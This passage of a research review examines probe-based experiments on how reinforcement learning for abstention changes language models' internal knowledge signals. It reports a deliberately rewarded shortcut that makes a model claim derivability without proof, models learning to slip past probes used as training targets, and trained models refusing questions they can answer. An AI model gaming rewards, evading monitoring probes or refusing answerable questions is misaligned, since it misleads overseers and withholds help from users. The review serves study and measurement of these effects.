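Both teams used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) for their main runs. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and scores each reply against the group's average reward, so the model learns nothing from a group if every reply earns the same reward. If all eight sampled replies confidently give the same wrong city, that group does not train the model to abstain. The model can learn to abstain on that question only if a sampled reply happens to say "I don't know", or if training on other questions changes how it answers this one.

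Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, measured how often groups provide no learning signal in a different task, where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to join a conversation or stay silent. At first, about 15 of every 16 groups provided none. Increasing the variety of replies and doubling the group size reduced this to about 3 in 16, but performance did not improve. A reward that penalised missed chances to speak mostly moved the model's threshold for speaking, as in the abstention experiments. The model missed 15.8% of its chances to speak, down from 57.9%, but it spoke at 79.0% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23.2%.

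The pull towards one reply can spread to questions where it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when reinforcement learning drives a model to always give the safe reply. One of their experiments used grade-school maths problems, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With a model that is right with probability *p* when it answers, answering pays more on average when

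*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. With a penalty of about 3, which makes answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right, the model kept answering most problems. With a penalty of about 9, which raises that threshold to 90%, it came to abstain on nearly every problem in both runs.

A model that judged its chances separately for each problem should have kept answering those it almost always got right, and an average accuracy of 70% probably includes many such problems. The collapse suggests that the model learned which of the two kinds of reply worked better largely across the whole set, without making good use of the differences between problems. The researchers did not test which internal signals the model had for these problems, so this is an inference from its replies.

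In a logic task, they found more direct evidence for a shared threshold. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured how much an update on one problem would change the model's choice on others. Updates affected problems with the opposite correct verdict about as much as problems with the same verdict (a ratio of 1.03). At this stage, training acted as if it were changing a single bias shared by all problems. Abstention may spread in the same way early in training, since a model that learns to say "I don't know" to one question can become more likely to say it to others.

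### Probes fitted before and after reinforcement learning

The same logic task provides the most direct before-and-after evidence. Each problem gave the model a list of facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal, and the model had to say whether the goal followed. For example, if A and B hold, A and B together imply C, and C implies D, then D is derivable. Changing one condition in a rule can make D underivable. The model could support an answer of "derivable" with a proof, or an answer of "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow.

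Bottman and Oblomkov first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to do the task, so it could give the right verdict on most problems. They then deliberately gave it a fixed reward for saying "derivable" without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only when the supporting list was correct. When the fixed reward was large enough, the model learned to say "derivable" almost every time.

Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to the model's activations to separate derivable from underivable problems. They then applied the frozen probe to ten models that had collapsed. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, so the activations still separated the two kinds well. But at its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. Training had raised the scores for underivable problems, though most were still below the scores for derivable ones. In models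 that stayed honest or recovered, the frozen probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate at the original cutoff.

In terms of the earlier accounts, the collapsed models show a threshold shift in the activations themselves. The frozen probe's scores moved past its cutoff, which stayed fixed. Judged by the probe's accuracy alone, the models seem to have lost the distinction between knowing and not knowing, but the AUROC shows that most of it remained.

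The signal in this experiment concerns whether a logical claim is true, which the model can work out from the problem. An abstention signal instead has to separate the facts a model has stored from those it lacks. The reward also pushed the model towards false claims rather than towards admitting ignorance. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can reverse a model's replies while leaving an internal distinction mostly intact, but it doesn't establish that abstention training also preserves the knowledge-awareness signal.

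Zhang and colleagues provide evidence closer to abstention, because their probes predict whether the model's answer to a factual question is right. They fitted one probe to the starting model and another to the model after accuracy training, using the activations at the last token of the reply. The refitted probes' AUROCs stayed fairly stable, but confidence scores taken from the model's outputs often became much worse for Llama, especially on NQ and TriviaQA. Training had made the readout worse, because it weakened the connection between the outputs and correctness more than it weakened the information in the activations.

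There are three reasons not to read this as a test of abstention training. The reward in these runs penalised abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, so it gave the model no incentive to develop a better signal for when to abstain. A refitted probe can find the information along a new direction, so a stable AUROC doesn't show that the signal kept its original direction. The probe reads the activations after the model has answered, so it may use information about the answer that wasn't available when the model could still abstain.

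The conversation study also compared activations across training, but abstaining there meant staying silent. Mendi and Bent fitted probes to predict whether the model would speak. In the base model, the probes' AUROC was 0.664 before the written reasoning began, close to the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text, and 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. In two models trained with reinforcement learning, the decision was also hard to predict before the reasoning and easy to predict afterwards, at every depth.

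In this experiment, reinforcement learning did not move the point at which the decision becomes readable, but it did not improve the decisions either. The macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 for the base model and 0.520 and 0.549 for the trained ones, and these differences were within the variation between training runs. We would expect similar activations when behaviour hardly changes, so the result is weak evidence about what happens inside a model that does learn to abstain better. Staying silent in a conversation also depends on whether a comment would help, so a model can have good reason to stay silent even when it knows the answer.

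## How a probe experiment could tell the accounts apart

Shi and colleagues probed a model before and after fine-tuning that damaged its abstention, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with training that rewarded only accuracy. Probing a model before and after abstention training itself could show whether the internal signal changes, provided the design separates a change in the signal from changes in the questions, prompt or reply. Small models would be enough. Yue and Vance report about three hours per training run on a single graphics processor, so ten runs would take about 30 hours.

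### Checkpoints, questions and labels

Researchers would train two sets of copies of the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps. They would train one set to abstain and give the other a reward that never favours abstention. Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so only the difference between the two sets would count as an effect of abstention training.

Each set needs several runs that differ only in their random seed. When Mendi and Bent repeated one reward with three seeds, the results varied more between seeds than between rewards. Yue and Vance trained Llama five times with the same judge at the same strictness, and the resulting models refused between 10% and 68% of the former-state capitals that Llama had known.

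The researchers would save checkpoints of each copy before training, at a few points during training and at the end. The intermediate checkpoints would show whether the abstention rate or the probe scores changed first. If the abstention rate jumps within a few dozen steps and the probe scores rise only much later, a sharper signal can't explain the early change in behaviour.

The experiment needs separate questions for training the model, fitting the probes and testing them. Splitting the questions at random is not enough. In Yue and Vance's study, 324 of the 750 PopQA test questions closely resembled a training question, with the same answer or similar wording. Researchers running the experiment would remove such pairs and also keep some whole categories of question out of training and probe fitting.

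At every checkpoint, the experimenters would block "I don't know", have the model answer every question, and label a question as known if the answer is right. The labels then reflect any facts the model gains or loses between checkpoints, and questions it would normally refuse still count as known if its forced answers are right.

Human annotators agreed with Yue and Vance's grading on 93.1% of the 189 answers they could settle. If 7% of labels were wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.86 would appear as about 0.81, and 0.98 as about 0.91. The same grader should label every checkpoint, because a change of grader could look like a change in the signal.

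Yue and Vance left 31 of their 814 runs out of comparisons between graders because those models abstained on at least 95% of test questions. A probe experiment should report such runs separately instead of dropping them, since these models are the most likely to have a damaged signal.

### Four probe scores and one score for behaviour

At each checkpoint, the researchers would fit a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, then apply every probe to every checkpoint. With five checkpoints, this gives 25 scores. For the original and final models alone, it gives four:

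| | Tested on the original model | Tested on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on the original model | Starting score | Frozen probe |
| Probe fitted on the trained model | Backward test | Refitted probe |

The frozen probe shows whether the original direction still separates known from unknown questions after training. The refitted probe shows whether any direction does, and the backward test shows whether the trained model's best direction already worked before training. All four results should be AUROCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, because training can shift a frozen probe's outputs past its cutoff, as it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task.

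If training targets a fixed probe's score, the model can learn to move its activations across the probe's dividing line without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with harmful replies. The probe's score then no longer measures what it did before training.

The researchers also need a score for behaviour. The abstention rate alone is a poor one because it depends on the threshold. A better one is the abstention margin, which is the log-probability of starting the reply with "I don't know" minus that of the most likely alternative. Its AUROC measures how well the model's own output ranks the questions, regardless of the threshold.

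Villuri and colleagues measured the equivalent margin between YES and NO in five models, testing each with 18 combinations of prompt wording, answer labels and option order. Accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the margins lay from the cutoff (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking changed much less. A change in wording between checkpoints could therefore look like a threshold shift.

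Probes can be just as sensitive to the prompt. Probes that Mendi and Bent fitted on three-line conversations did little better than chance on full conversations with the same model. The prompt must stay identical at every checkpoint, or a frozen probe may fail for reasons unrelated to training.

### What each account predicts

The numbers in the next table are invented. They extend the noisy-readout example from the first section to 1,000 test questions, 600 known and 400 unknown, with the same labels before and after training. Before training, the probe's AUROC is 0.86, the abstention margin's is 0.70, and the model refuses 3% of the known questions and 13% of the unknown ones. After training, it answers about 550 questions in every case.

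| What training changed | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Abstention margin | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Backward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | 33% | 63% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Readout improvement | 23% | 77% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sharpening along the old direction | 23% | 77% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Sharpening along a new direction | 23% | 77% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
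| Rotation of the signal, with a threshold shift | 33% | 63% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Damage to the signal | 39% | 54% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Under a threshold shift, only the refusal rates change. Mendi and Bent found this pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own correct decisions about whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right in about 13% of the test cases, but in one version they made it right in half of the training examples. The model's macro-F1 fell from 0.536 to 0.357, while its AUROC rose from 0.637 to 0.66.

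Under readout improvement, the probe scores also stay the same, but the abstention margin rises towards them, and in this example it reaches them. A partial rise, to 0.80 for instance, would mean that the model still doesn't use some of the information a probe can find.

Signal sharpening and readout improvement produce the same refusal rates here, so the probes are needed to tell them apart. If training moves known and unknown questions further apart along the old direction, both the frozen and refitted probes improve. If it adds information along a new direction, only the refitted probe improves, and its direction does worse on the original model. In either case, the gain has to carry over to kinds of question held out of both training and probe fitting. Otherwise the model may only have learned which kinds of question the training graders rejected.

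Rotation changes the signal's direction but not the amount of information it carries. The table assumes a 75° rotation, which leaves the frozen probe little better than chance. An experimenter who used only the frozen probe would conclude that the signal had collapsed, while one who used only a refitted probe would see no change. When training damages the signal, both probes' scores fall, but the backward test can still reach 0.86 because the trained model's direction works on the original activations.

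Real results will probably mix these patterns, and small changes are hard to detect. The 95% interval around the 0.66 in Mendi and Bent's experiment ran from 0.58 to 0.74, so their data could not rule out a modest gain or loss. An AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.011 with 600 known and 400 unknown questions. With 60 known and 40 unknown, the standard error is about 0.036, so a rise from 0.86 to 0.90 could easily be chance.

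### Detecting the plan instead of the knowledge

After abstention training, the activations at the last token of the prompt may contain a decision to say "I don't know" as well as the signal that the decision should depend on. A refitted probe could then score well by detecting the decision, and the result would look like signal sharpening.

Mendi and Bent's conversation task shows how easily a probe can read such a decision. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose whether to speak or stay silent without written reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a classifier that used only the text. The model still spoke at 27.6% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so the choice the probe detected was often wrong.

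A probe that also detects a model's plan to refuse is most misleading when the model refuses questions it can answer, as Yue and Vance's models did with the capitals of former states. Suppose 100 of the 600 known questions in the invented test are about such capitals, and the trained model refuses all of them but no other known question. Suppose also that the underlying signal is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.86 on the capitals and on everything else. The probe would still give the capitals the lowest scores.

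If the labels come from forced answers, the capitals count as known, and the probe ranks each one below every unknown question. The AUROC is (500 × 0.86 + 100 × 0) / 600, or about 0.72. If the labels come from the model's ordinary replies, the refused capitals count as unknown, which brings the unknown questions to 500, and the probe appears to rank the capitals perfectly. The AUROC is then (400 × 0.86 + 100 × 1) / 500, or about 0.89.

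| What the probe detects | Labels from forced answers | Labels from ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Knowledge, and the plan to refuse the capitals | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Depending on the labels, a model's knowledge signal could therefore seem sharper or damaged even though it has not changed. Categories other than capitals are also at risk. On 2,569 fresh PopQA questions, Yue and Vance found that Llama models trained with strict judges refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and almost unanimously. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42% of these questions, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

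Forced answers remove the error in the labels, but a refitted probe may still rely on the plan. The plan and the knowledge agree on most ordinary questions, so fitting the probe on those questions does little to separate the two. The researchers could check this in three ways.

One way to tell the accounts apart is to calculate the probe's AUROC on the refused questions only. Since the model plans to refuse all of them, a probe that detected only the plan would score about 0.5. A probe that detected knowledge would do better, though not as well as on the full set, because the refused questions exclude those with the strongest signals. In the readout improvement example, the AUROC would fall from 0.86 to about 0.73. The right comparison is the AUROC for the original model on the same questions, since that model had no plan to refuse them.

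A stricter check uses pairs of models with similar knowledge and different plans. Training with Yue and Vance's edited graders could produce such pairs, because the graders' verdicts on 12 training answers largely determined whether a model refused the former-state capitals. Researchers would fit probes on other categories and apply them to the capitals in both models. A probe that detects knowledge should score the capitals similarly in the two models, whereas a probe that detects the plan should score them much lower in the model that refuses them.

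Researchers could also probe earlier tokens and layers, such as the last token of the name in the middle layers. A gain that appears only in the late layers at the end of the prompt is more likely to come from the readout. This check is less conclusive, because training could also make the model form its plan earlier.

### A large gain that proved little

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, May 2026) shows how far a probe's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the intended concept. The study used five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. It trained one copy of each model on correct answers to a set of questions and another on plausible wrong answers to the same questions. It then tested whether probes could separate the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" copies.

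Before fine-tuning, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84. Afterwards, the best probes reached or nearly reached 1.0, a gain of 0.16 to 0.28. These gains are larger than the 0.12 gain in the invented example of sharpening.

But the probes separated two differently tuned copies of the model, which could differ for many reasons. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes told these apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so LoRA training had left detectable traces in the activations regardless of what the data contained. The first layer also does very little processing, so its activations are unlikely to represent whether an answer is true.

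The fingerprint and the "honesty" direction were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.05, so the fingerprint probably does not account for the whole gain. Removing the fingerprint still worsened the honesty probe's predictions, raising log-loss by 4% to 23%. Zolfaghari cautions that the rise in separability does not by itself prove that fine-tuning strengthened a representation related to honesty.

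The tests on new questions gave conflicting results. Probes transferred almost perfectly to exam questions from another dataset in four of the five models, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of the original questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on wording, but that does not explain why it worked on entirely different questions. A fingerprint would be expected to carry over to both the different and the reworded questions. The original computing environment was lost, so the models in the rewording test may have had different training settings, which could explain part of the drop.

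The abstention experiment avoids the simplest form of this error by comparing known and unknown questions within one checkpoint. Every activation then carries the same checkpoint's fingerprint, so a probe cannot use it to separate the two groups. Pooling "known" activations from one checkpoint with "unknown" activations from another would bring the error back.

### Controls for the probe scores

A few further controls deal with other ways in which a score can rise without a sharper signal:

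- Text-only baseline: a classifier that sees only the words of the question. Earlier studies showed that question wording and popularity can explain much of a probe's score. The researchers should refit this baseline on each checkpoint's labels, because training may change which questions the model can answer and make the labels easier to predict from the text. What matters is whether the probe's lead over the baseline grows.
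- Shuffled labels: the same probe fitted to randomly reassigned labels. This shows how high a score the procedure can produce by chance. When Mendi and Bent fitted probes to five shuffled categories, balanced accuracy was about 0.29, although guessing gives 0.20.
- Held-out categories: kinds of question that appear in neither the training nor the probe-fitting data. When Yue and Vance's grader wrongly rejected answers mainly from eight types of question, 77% to 87% of the effect carried over to new questions of those types. When it rejected answers from a random half of the questions of every type, only 4% did. A probe that had learned the same types would look sharper on new examples of them and gain nothing elsewhere.
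- Nested validation for choosing layers: the researchers choose the best layer using only the probe-fitting questions, then test that layer once. Choosing it on the test questions would inflate the result, as it did in Brzezinka's runs with shuffled labels. In Villuri and colleagues' study of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the nested procedure chose layer 18 in all 30 repetitions, and the score changed by no more than 0.001. On smaller test sets, the difference could be much larger. The trained model's best layer may differ from the original's, so both need the same search.
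- Vote rule: the share of matching answers among the original model's 32 samples, which Yue and Vance's trained models did not beat in choosing questions. If the refitted probe improves but does not pass the vote's AUROC, training has probably made information available in one pass that the original model showed only over many samples. A probe that beats the vote, especially on errors that most samples agree on, would be better evidence of new information.

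The second set of copies, which never learned to abstain, needs the same tests. If a probe refitted on these copies improves as much, the improvement came from practice at answering questions.

### Swapping activations between checkpoints

Even with these controls, the probes would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can patch activations between checkpoints. They run the same question through the original and trained models and, at a middle layer, replace one model's activations at every token with the other's. This creates a hybrid with early layers from one checkpoint and late layers from the other.

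The next table continues the example with invented AUROCs for the abstention margin of these hybrids. It assumes that the early layers compute the signal and the late layers read it out.

| Early layers | Late layers | Threshold shift | Readout improvement | Sharpening along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Original | Trained | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
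| Trained | Original | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If training improved the readout, the hybrid with the trained late layers would show the gain. If it sharpened the signal, the hybrid with the trained early layers would show it. If training only shifted the threshold, some hybrids would abstain at a different rate, but they would rank the questions equally well. If training both sharpened the signal and improved the readout, each hybrid would show part of the gain, and the fully trained model would do better than either.

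The boundary between early and late layers is uncertain, so researchers should repeat the swap at many layers. If the hybrid with trained early layers shows the gain only once the swap point passes layer 20 of 32, training probably acted near layer 20. Researchers could then check whether the probe's score for the signal had already peaked before that layer. If it had, the change is in the readout.

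Patching also keeps activations closer to their natural range than the strong steering in some earlier experiments did, because each value comes from a real run on the same question. But the two checkpoints may represent information differently. In Du and colleagues' study, activations from a post-trained model often failed when patched into its base model. So even if training had sharpened the signal, a hybrid with trained early layers and original late layers could rank questions badly because the original layers can't use the new activations.

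To check for this, the researchers would block "I don't know" in each hybrid and test whether it still answers about as many questions correctly as the two complete models. They would also build the same hybrids from the copies that never learned to abstain. If those hybrids fail in the same way, the failure comes from fine-tuning in general, and the swap can't show where abstention training made its change.
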